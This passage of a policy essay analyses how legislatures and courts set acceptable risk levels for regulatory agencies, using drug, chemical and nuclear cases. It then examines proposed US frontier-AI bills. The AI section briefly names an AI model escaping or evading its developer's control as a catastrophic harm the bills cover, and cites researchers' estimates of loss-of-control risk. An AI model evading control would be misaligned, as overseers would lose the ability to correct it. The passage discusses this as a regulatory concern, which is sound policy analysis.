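European courts have directly addressed the question that US courts avoid. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member governments, banned the use of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make farm animals grow faster. The ministers feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and to similar antibiotics that doctors needed. The EU's scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

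The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). It held that political institutions must decide what level of risk is unacceptable, while experts assess how large the risk is. Expertise gives scientists authority about facts but not the democratic responsibility needed to exercise public power. The institutions may therefore depart from expert advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. They may act before the evidence is complete, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and they may not demand zero risk.

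This is close to what Aranson and colleagues wanted for the United States. It also fits a European rule from the 1958 case *Meroni*, that political institutions may not give outside bodies wide discretion over policy. But the separation is much clearer in law than in practice. For new drugs, EMA's scientific committee weighs the benefits against the risks. The European Commission makes the formal decision, but it almost always follows the committee's advice. The experts therefore in effect made the judgment that tolebrutinib was worth its danger to the liver.

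It can also be unclear which politicians are responsible for a decision. In 2023 the member governments could not reach the required majority either for or against renewing approval of glyphosate, a common weedkiller. The decision then fell to the Commission, whose members are not elected to that office, and it renewed the approval for ten years. Ministers also may not be closer to an informed public than scientists are, since they may respond to public alarm or to farmers. The European rule at least makes it clear that someone has chosen a level of risk, and that the choice is not a scientific finding.

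### Would a stricter test reduce divergence?

A stricter American test could easily change the wording of statutes without changing any agency's decisions. Congress might satisfy it by listing factors that an agency must consider, such as the severity of a disease and the availability of other treatments. Unless Congress also said how much weight to give each factor, agencies with very different attitudes to risk could all comply, just as the cautious agency and the lax one in the earlier approval example both weighed benefit against harm.

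Past cases support this doubt. Courts worried about excessive delegation when they reviewed the benzene limit, the air quality limits and the rule on locking off machines, but all three survived or came back with the same substance. Those courts were not applying Gorsuch's test, so the comparison is imperfect. But Hickman (2021) also expects a new test to change less than either side thinks, because courts would have to apply it one statute at a time and delegations are common and varied.

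Congress would make a difference by writing a number into the statute. Suppose it had capped the risk from a workplace chemical at 1 death per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime. By the Labor Department's estimates, and assuming risk rises in proportion to exposure, the benzene limit would have had to be about 0.1 parts per million, ten times stricter than the one the department adopted. Some plants might have closed. Legislators would have had to defend either the closures or more deaths, the choice Rehnquist accused them of avoiding.

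A number chosen in advance can also be wrong, and it doesn't change with new evidence. Legislators might choose one that suits an organized industry, and an agency that obeyed the statute would then accept more risk than the public would. If courts struck down the old provision and Congress could not agree on a new one, workers might have no enforceable limit.

The best case for a stricter test may be that vague statutes also let agencies do too little. The American Constitution Society's *Toward a Non-Delegation Doctrine That (Even) Progressives Could Like* argues that broad discretion is now as likely to lead to inaction as to vigorous regulation, and that agencies have used it since 2017 to weaken environmental rules. A statute that set a minimum level of protection would stop an agency from going below it under any president. But Congress can already write such a statute, and the Supreme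 Court decided in 2025 that it doesn't have to.

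## Which controls keep an agency's risk decisions close to what the public wants?

Courts mostly check whether an agency stayed within its statute and explained its decisions, so Congress and the president are mainly responsible for keeping those decisions about risk close to what the public wants. They can correct an agency after a mistake or design its procedures to make the mistake less likely, but they can't check everything. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) reports that federal agencies finalized more than 2,800 rules in 2013, while Congress passed 72 laws.

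### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced two terms that political scientists still use. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their staff routinely inspect an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they act only when the press, interest groups or constituents complain.

Congress can oversee agencies with little effort when other people watch them and raise an alarm by complaining. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain that Congress may control even agencies it seldom inspects, because officials who expect a complaint to reach a committee may behave well enough that nobody complains. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the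 Administrative State*, concludes that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for it. However, a hearing can push an agency away from what the public wants as well as toward it.

The main weakness of alarms for public risk is that the alarm is often the accident itself. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Within weeks, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Congress then held hearings and tightened the certification law in 2020. A committee that routinely asked for such estimates might have seen this one before the second crash, but its staff would have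 had to know what to ask for.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise alarms are usually the groups with most to gain or lose, so their views are nearly always more extreme than those of Congress or the agency. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, work out when legislators can cope with an agency's greater expertise and when delegating amounts to giving up control. In a related model of theirs that Bawn describes, legislators can believe a complaint if it took money or effort to make, if its author would suffer for lying, or if its author wants what they want. A drug company that will be back next year with another product has a reputation to protect, so it has more to lose by exaggerating than residents fighting a single waste site.

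### Why legislators hear about accidents

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count. Patients harmed by a refusal rarely know it, so they seldom complain.

AIDS was an exception. In October 1988, protesters surrounded FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They were organized, and they knew which drugs they were waiting for. FDA sped up access to drugs for fatal diseases over the next few years, and Congress passed the user-fee law in 1992. So people who are losing a benefit can set off an alarm if they know who they are.

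*Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) traces the problem to outside information that is lopsided in this way. Legislators respond with lopsided rules for controlling the agency, which make its decisions biased and inconsistent. This can happen even when nobody misjudges a probability, as a simple example shows.

Suppose half of all new products are safe and half are harmful. Approving a safe one is a gain of 1 for the public, and approving a harmful one is a loss of 4. Officials can tell whether a product is safe by studying it, but the effort is a loss of 1 to them. If they study every product, they approve only the safe half, and the public gains an average of 0.5 per product. Legislators can't observe whether officials have studied anything. They hear about an accident when a harmful product reaches the market, but they don't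 hear about refusals. The largest penalty they can impose on an official is 10.

If legislators punish every accident, officials lose 5 per product on average by approving everything without study, and only 1, the effort of studying, if they study. They lose nothing by refusing everything, because they then never cause an accident. Officials therefore refuse everything, and a heavier penalty for accidents would not change that.

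Legislators can fix this only by checking refusals too. Half of all refusals made without study are wrong, so if legislators check one refusal in five and punish the mistakes, officials who refuse everything lose an average of 1 per product, the same as if they studied each one. Checking slightly more often makes study the better choice for officials. Legislators never need to check approvals, because accidents reveal the mistaken ones.

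Checking a refusal means redoing much of the agency's work. When officials study every product, they refuse half, so legislators have to check about one product in ten. If each check costs more than 5, checking costs more than the 0.5 per product it gains, and sensible legislators stop. The agency then refuses everything, and the public gets none of the safe products even though legislators and officials have all calculated correctly.

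Legislators might instead reward officials with 3 for each approval that leads to no known accident. If all harm comes to light, studying products gains officials 0.5 on average, which is more than they gain by approving or refusing without study. But if the harm takes years to appear and people trace only 30% of harmful products back to the approval, approving without study gains officials about 1.05, so they approve everything. The same officials can be much too cautious about sudden harm and much too lax about slow harm, depending on what outsiders can see.

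In *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue that decisions also become biased and inconsistent when legislators' tools are simple and their information is coarse compared with the complexity of what the agency regulates. For example, an agency might oversee a dam and a port, where accidents do equal damage. Careful regulation cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 1% at the dam, and from 60% to 50% at the port. Legislators learn only whether an accident happened, and they can only investigate or do nothing.

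If the odds that the agency was careless start out even, an accident at the dam raises the chance to 91%. An accident at the port raises it only to 55%, because accidents are common there even when the agency is careful. It is therefore reasonable to investigate accidents at the dam but not at the port. An agency that dislikes investigations will then concentrate on the dam, although care at the port would prevent slightly more accidents.

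Rare dangers thus get more attention than common ones. Voters' mistakes about risk could also explain this, since Viscusi reports that they overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. The two explanations call for different remedies. Teaching people statistics might reduce their mistakes, but it would not solve the problem at the dam and the port. For that, legislators would need inspection reports showing how careful the agency had been at both.

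### Keeping critics quiet

Officials may also favor whichever group can embarrass them. In Leaver (2007), *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, an official wants to make good decisions but also to look competent. A regulated firm knows when the official has made a mistake, but publicizes it only if the official was too tough. This doesn't worry able officials, who are usually right. Less able officials are generous too often because the firm won't expose errors in its favor, so the firm benefits without bribing anyone.

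Leaver studied whether longer terms in office change how often US state commissions review electricity rates. A commission ought to review a utility's rates when its costs fall, but the utility would rather avoid this. Longer terms should lead to more of these reviews if regulators mainly fear for their reputations, but fewer if firms buy regulators, because a firm gains more from bribing someone who will stay. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, and about 12 points when costs were lowest. An extra year was also associated with household bills about $20 a year lower.

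This result concerns electricity prices, not a safety risk, and a safety agency may face loud critics on both sides. It still deserves weight, because longer terms have almost no drawbacks. At federal commissions, a longer term now protects commissioners less than it did, because after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss most of them before it ends.

### Steering an agency through its procedures

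In the late 1980s, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress can control an agency without knowing the right answers to the questions the agency decides. Through what political scientists call deck-stacking, Congress only has to decide which constituents should have influence, then write procedures that give them that influence.

De Figueiredo and Stiglitz describe how procedural requirements help groups that Congress favors influence agencies. When an agency must publish a proposed rule and accept comments, these groups get a warning and can alert their allies in Congress. When an agency must write an environmental impact statement, environmental groups gain a role in the process that courts will often enforce. Waiting periods, such as the 30 days before a final rule takes effect, give these groups time to mobilize.

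Noll (1996), in *Reforming Risk Regulation*, applies the argument to public risk. Neither voters nor the politicians they elect can judge most technical dangers. The politically safest design is an agency that reacts strongly when people are frightened and otherwise listens mostly to industry. Noll thinks this is a better explanation than any general taste for caution or risk for why regulation is harsh in some places and absent in others.

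One of his examples is the burden of proof, because whoever bears it usually loses when the facts are uncertain. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective, but the FDA has to show that a natural toxin in food is hazardous before limiting it.

A rule about who must prove harm or safety, and how strongly, sets an acceptable level of risk even if it doesn't state one. The product in the earlier approval example has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 4, so the public would want it whenever the chance of harm was under 20%. If the agency can ban it only by showing that harm is more likely than not, a product with a 30% chance of harm stays on sale, at an average loss of 0.5. If the company has to show that the chance of harm is below 5%, a product with a 10% chance stays off the market, although it would provide an average gain of 0.5.

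The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Its early supporters wanted companies to prove that new chemicals were safe, but Congress put the burden on EPA. Congress also left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market, and EPA managed to restrict only five of them in 40 years. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that a new chemical can't go on sale until EPA has made a finding about its safety.

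Congress can also decide who has standing, meaning the right to take part in a proceeding or challenge the result in court. Noll recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission at first shut environmentalists and electricity customers out of licensing, and no license was significantly delayed. After Congress gave environmentalists a hearing, licensing took longer and safety rules became stricter. He blames these changes for making nuclear power unprofitable, which is probably too simple, since construction costs also rose for reasons that had little to do with licensing. But the history does show that the NRC's new rule on faster hearings could affect more than scheduling.

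Outsiders can also set an agency's agenda by petitioning it to act. The dangers that frighten people enough to petition are often not the largest. In 1987, EPA staff ranked environmental problems by risk and found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the ranking. Companies can exploit such fears. Noll describes how investors in direct-current electricity convinced several states in the 19th century that alternating current was more dangerous, which delayed a better technology for years.

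The evidence is less clear on whether procedures give Congress what it wants. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested the idea on a reform of Medicare's fees for doctors. If comment procedures favored the reform's intended beneficiaries, the agency should have responded most to doctors whose fees were due to rise, but it responded more to those who expected cuts. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz found little direct evidence on whether procedures keep agencies faithful to legislators.

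Comments are an even weaker link to the public. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz report that agencies often settle a rule's content before asking for comments, and that the useful comments come mostly from a few interested groups. One scholar found that most comments on a financial privacy rule came from individuals, few of whom knew the difference between the regulation and the statute behind it.

### Would voters tolerate a more consistent system?

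Noll considers three popular reforms: a special court for appeals about health and safety rules, a yearly limit on the total cost of new regulations, and a stronger central reviewer, somewhat like the expert group Breyer wanted. Each would impose more discipline after frightened people had demanded protection, and would sometimes deny them that protection. Voters can't tell whether officials refused because the danger was small or because industry had captured them. It is rational for voters to suspect capture, and they will punish politicians who allow these refusals. Noll concludes that most reforms conflict with democratic responsiveness and so would not last.

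In January 2001, at the end of the Clinton presidency, EPA cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. EPA estimated that this would cost about $200 million a year and bring measurable benefits of $140 million to $198 million, so it was reasonable to reconsider the rule. When the Bush administration suspended it for review, critics accused the administration of letting people drink poison. The House voted to forbid a weaker limit, and EPA kept the limit at 10.

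But other reforms have survived. Within months of Noll's article, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and let EPA consider cost when setting drinking water limits. The pesticide law, which passed the House 417 to 0, also required an extra margin of safety for children, so legislators could accept tiny cancer risks and still tell voters they were protecting families. White House review of regulations, a mild version of the central reviewer, has lasted since 1981 under presidents of both parties.

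Limits on total regulatory cost have done worse, as Noll would expect. President Trump introduced one in 2017, President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump brought back a stricter one in 2025. Canada has had a statutory limit since 2015, but it covers the cost of paperwork rather than of safety measures, so it seldom reduces protection.

I think Noll is right that voters punish politicians who visibly remove a protection, but wrong to expect that reaction to nearly every reform. A reform can last if it comes with new protection or if few people notice it. Unnoticed reforms should worry us somewhat, because people can't object to a choice they don't know about.

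He also measures responsiveness by what voters demand now. A reform could disappoint frightened voters and still reduce divergence, although those voters would need some reason to believe it had.

Noll proposes spending more on finding dangers early and publicizing them, so that the government rather than the media chooses what people worry about. The government has partly tried this with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In 1988, federal health officials urged Americans to test their homes. Most households have never done so, though EPA attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to radon. Publicity does not reliably create concern about a natural hazard that is no one's fault. If it did, an agency with unusual views about risk would have much more power to spread them.

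### Numbers and cost-benefit analysis

A risk ceiling does better than full discretion in the delegation model, but in practice somebody has to calculate whether a plant or product is below it. The NRC's safety goals are a nonbinding policy that sets limits on the risk reactors add for nearby residents. Nobody can observe such small risks directly, so NRC staff check whether the estimated chance of serious core damage is below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, using models that depend heavily on the plant owners' work.

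The goals also cover only deaths. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed few people, if any. A reactor could meet a ceiling on deaths even if an accident would force a whole region to evacuate. This is another case of the multitask problem, so a ceiling needs to cover every kind of harm that people care much about.

The Netherlands has gone further with floods. Its law aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The government turns this into a required strength for each stretch of dike, and sets stricter requirements where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. Engineers can then say which dikes fall short, and politicians have to pay to strengthen them or admit that they won't. The calculation is possible because the country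 has centuries of flood records, which a new technology would lack.

Required cost-benefit analysis is best at catching rules that spend enormous sums on tiny risks, as some Superfund cleanups did. It can also justify stricter rules, as in 1985, when EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded gasoline by about 90% after its economists found that the benefits would be several times the cost. But the lead rule may not be typical. Economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and found little sign that such analysis had greatly improved regulation overall.

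White House review tends to pull rules toward the president's preferences, whether or not the public shares them. The first Trump administration cut the official estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide from around $50 to less than $10, partly by leaving out harm abroad. The Biden administration restored the earlier figure, and EPA later raised it to about $190. With changes that large, the same rule could pass a cost-benefit test under one president and fail it under the next.

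Central review also mainly catches rules that an agency proposes, not dangers it ignores. In 2001 the White House office began sending agencies letters to urge them to act, and it used one to ask FDA to require that food labels list trans fat, but it has sent few of these letters. The president also doesn't simply dictate the results. In a survey that de Figueiredo and Stiglitz cite, agency officials rated the White House's influence over their policies only slightly higher than that of congressional committees.

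### Separate bodies and charges for harm

Giving risk decisions to a separate body, as the pathogen bill would, helps when an agency neglects safety to promote the activity it regulates. A milder option is to separate only the investigation of accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make rules, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. By its own count, regulators and companies adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is encouraging, though they might have made some of those changes anyway. The board also usually starts work after people have died.

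Economists would prefer to charge whoever creates a risk for the expected harm. An agency that loses in court may hardly notice, because a central government fund pays most judgments against federal agencies. Charging the agency's own budget would make it weigh the harm, unless Congress gave the money back.

The charge is hard to calculate. At $10 million per life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates for influenza research would have a laboratory owe between $20 billion and $14 trillion a year, so the work would stop. Using Fouchier's estimate of the odds of an escape, the laboratory would owe less than $430,000 a year, even assuming the resulting pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people. Somebody would still have to choose which estimate to use, and the charge would be only as accurate as that estimate.

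Requiring laboratories to buy insurance would at least leave the risk estimate to a company that loses money if the estimate is too low. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic, so premiums would not reflect the full danger, as they don't for nuclear reactors. Charges are therefore more useful for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

### Votes, staff and citizen panels

Legislators could keep the largest decisions for themselves. Since 1996 Congress has been able to overturn a new regulation with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. It overturned one in the first 20 years, then 16 in 2017 and 2018. The first, in 2001, was a rule on repetitive strain, which the Labor Department had expected to prevent about 460,000 injuries a year at a cost of $4.5 billion. The law forbids an agency to issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation,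 and the department has never tried to do so.

The REINS Act, which the House has passed several times but the Senate has not, would go further by requiring Congress to approve every major rule before it took effect. Agencies issue perhaps 50 to 100 such rules in a typical year, so Congress might have to vote on about as many rules as it passed laws in 2013. If Congress were too busy or divided to act, the danger a rule was meant to reduce would remain. Legislators would have to take responsibility for rules they approved, but they could avoid it by letting a rule expire. Requiring approval makes more sense for a few very large decisions, such as whether to allow a new kind of hazard.

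For such votes, legislators need advice from people who don't work for the agency. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority closed it to save money. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly half the average cost of one early Superfund cleanup. Congress's audit office now has a science team that does some of this work. Good staff could check the refusals that never set off an alarm, and so lower the cost of inspection in the earlier example. I don't know of any evidence that the old office changed how much risk agencies accepted, but a few better decisions would have paid for it.

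Citizen panels, unlike experts, can show what ordinary people want once they know more. South Korea's new president had promised to stop work on two partly built reactors, but in 2017 his government instead asked 471 citizens, chosen to resemble the population, to study the question for about a month. At the start, about 37% favored finishing the reactors, 28% favored stopping, and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them, but 53% also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the future. The government accepted both answers.

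The citizen panel came close to directly measuring how far an agency's decisions diverge from what the public wants, because it separated people's first reaction from their considered view. The process halted construction for about three months, so no government could repeat it for every drug or pesticide. A panel could instead decide how much weight an agency should give to different harms, and leave the agency to apply those weights to each case. The organizers still have to choose which experts the citizens hear, which gives anyone who wants a particular answer an obvious way to interfere.

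### When the legislature departs from the public

De Figueiredo and Stiglitz distinguish judging an agency by what Congress would have enacted with the agency's time and expertise from judging it by what the typical voter would have chosen with the same advantages. Most controls bring an agency closer to Congress, which brings it closer to voters only if Congress is closer to voters than the agency is.

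In the delegation model's earlier case, where the agency prefers 0.3 more risk than the public and legislators prefer 0.1 more, full discretion causes the public an average loss of 0.090. The legislators' ceiling of 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.063. If legislators could learn the facts and decide each case themselves, the loss would fall to 0.010.

Now suppose legislators prefer 0.3 more risk than the public does, and the agency only 0.1 more. If the agency decides freely, the loss is 0.010. Legislators would want to make it permit more risk, and the minimum they would choose, 0.5, raises the loss to about 0.047. If they decided each case themselves, the loss would be 0.090. Stronger control by the legislature therefore reduces the loss more when legislators are closer to the public than the agency is, and increases it more when they are further away.

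| Remedy | What it fixes best | Main cost | If legislators depart from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarms | Mistakes that somebody notices | Often comes after the harm | Legislators ignore the alarms they dislike |
| Procedures | Groups with no say in decisions | Delay | They favor legislators' own supporters |
| Risk ceiling | Familiar hazards with long records | Becomes outdated | It is in the wrong place, but voters can see it |
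| Cost-benefit analysis and central review | Huge spending on tiny risks | Delay and disputed values | Depends on whether the president is any closer |
| Separate risk body | Promotion that crowds out safety | Too much caution | Legislators can cut its budget |
| Charges for harm | Frequent, moderate harms | Someone has to estimate the harm | Legislators can refund the money |
| Legislative approval | A few very large decisions | Legislators' time | It makes the problem worse |
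| Technical staff | Legislators who lack the facts | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Legislators get their own way more easily |
| Citizen panels | Disputes about values | Weeks or months per question | They expose the gap but can't close it |

An agency may protect the public from elected politicians who favor an industry. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models a decision that relies on information from an outside party, such as a company. An agency with suitable preferences can get better information out of the company than an elected leader could. Something similar happens when the FDA refuses to approve a drug until its maker runs another trial. A senator friendly with the company might have accepted less evidence, leaving the company no reason to find out more. Tai suggests that defending against industries that capture politicians may be a reason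 to create agencies. This defense works only while politicians leave the agency alone, and an industry that has captured them will presumably press them to interfere.

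## How does the problem arise in governing AI?

Congress has not yet passed a law that tells an agency how much risk to accept from frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The companies that build these models still mostly decide that themselves. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest that the Trump administration already in effect requires companies to get approval before releasing a model, but without a mandate from Congress to do so. By early December 2026, members of Congress and one leading AI company had proposed several mandates that would give an agency very different instructions about risk.

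### What the FRONTIER Act would weigh

The leading bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, take in more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI.

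Each of these very large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, this body would report on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. They are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Like the instruction FDA follows for drugs, this one requires balancing benefits against risks but doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

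However, the test counts any benefit, but it counts a harm only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must also happen in certain ways, such as through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 separate incidents would pose no catastrophic risk under this definition. Other laws might deal with those deaths, but the verifier would not have to weigh them, so the test favors approval.

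The test also compares total benefits with total expected harm, so a developer can pass it without taking precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. Spending another $1 billion on safeguards might halve the chance of disaster, which would be worth $5 billion, but the test doesn't require this because the model already passes.

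If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the same model passes only if the chance is below about 1 in 800,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely for a new technology. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Those answers were about AI in general, not one model, but they are so far above 1 in 800,000 that a verifier who took them seriously might fail every frontier model. Another verifier might consider extinction too speculative to count and pass them all, and both could say they had applied the statute.

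### Who would apply the test

The bill would create an unusually long chain of delegation. Congress would instruct the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license verifiers, who would judge the developers. Each developer would choose its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and each verifier would propose its own methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. The acceptable level of risk might therefore actually be decided in a technical appendix to a license application.

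Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its license for passing a model that turned out not to meet the standard. But a verifier known for strictness might still lose customers.

The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that the auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would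 be harder for AI, because the danger of a model is much harder to measure than smoke, but Congress could easily copy the lottery and the common fund.

A bad report would not by itself keep a model off the market. The developer would have to describe what it planned to do about the problems, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The Under Secretary's rules might require some corrections, but the July text contains no general ban on releasing a model that fails the balancing test.

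The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the computing threshold that determines which models are covered, but not to lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the new office only in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several complicated sets of rules, and the bill provides no general budget for this. The office would also belong to a department whose main purpose is to help American business, and the Secretary, who is responsible for that purpose too, would make the final decision on emergency orders. The department would therefore have competing mandates, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, but the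 conflict would be milder because the department would not build the models.

The bill's July text would have barred states from adding certain requirements for AI developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) named laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. By December, Trahan had published a revised version without Obernolte, who was still in talks with her. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

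### When the government could stop a model

The July bill would use a different standard in emergencies. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This finding would not depend on the model's benefits. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Courts could generally review only final orders, and would have to uphold them unless they were arbitrary or unlawful.

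The Secretary's power to stop a model would depend largely on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This could mean that the disaster must be about to happen, or only that the risk must already exist, in which case the Secretary could stop a model today because it might cause a disaster in several years. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would choose between these readings themselves. The bill also requires a risk to be "material" but doesn't say how probable it must be.

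Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a similar trigger. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The order of events would differ, because the government would have to convince a judge in Washington before it could block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

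The FRONTIER Act stops the model while the developer argues against the halt, but Anthropic's draft lets it keep running while the government argues for one. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 10% chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but a judge who required proof that the attack would probably happen would let the model keep running.

Requiring a danger to be imminent makes sense when officials can see it approaching and stop it at the last moment, which is harder with AI. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. A model that evades control may also give little warning. An agency that waits for evidence good enough for a court may therefore act too late.

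There is a case for the draft, though. A power to halt products worth billions of dollars is easy to abuse, and a president could use it against a company that had criticized him. A judge who rules first protects against this better than one who rules months later. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates.

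Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to go further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The plan is only an outline, so whoever drafted the bill would set the exact risk standard.

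An agency could enforce the waiting period without estimating any risk. It works like the fixed rule in the delegation model, which may be a good choice when nobody knows much. But a company could wait 90 days and learn nothing, so the delay would help only if somebody used it to test the AI model.

### Licenses, reasonable care and waivers

Two other proposals are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the bills,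 but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

If AI developers needed a license, the burden of proof would fall on them, as it does on drug makers. The agency would then probably wrongly refuse more systems and wrongly approve fewer. Industry influence or review deadlines could have the opposite effect.

In September, senators were discussing another standard, a duty of care. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports.

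A duty of care would cover some failures that the FRONTIER Act's balancing test misses. The developer in the earlier example, which skipped safeguards that cost $1 billion and were worth $5 billion, would pass the balancing test but would probably not have taken reasonable care. However, a developer could satisfy the duty by taking every sensible precaution and still fail the balancing test, because its model's remaining risk exceeded the benefits. A statute that combined the two tests would be better than one that used either alone.

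The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change a federal regulation that stood in the way of an AI product. The company would describe the benefits it expected and how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers. The agency that wrote the regulation would have 90 days to respond. The White House office could treat silence as consent, and it could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total.

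Waivers can be useful, since Congress and the agencies wrote many rules without AI in mind. A rule that requires a human driver to check the mirrors serves no purpose in a driverless car. But the final decision would pass from an agency that knows the hazard to an office whose job is largely to promote technology.

The rule on silence has a precedent. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after its maker applied, unless FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide and kept declaring it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey prevented a disaster under a system that favored approval, but only because she kept objecting under heavy pressure from the company. In 1962 Congress required FDA to approve a new drug before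 it could be sold.

| Proposal or law | Who decides | What triggers action | Who must make the case | Are benefits weighed? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
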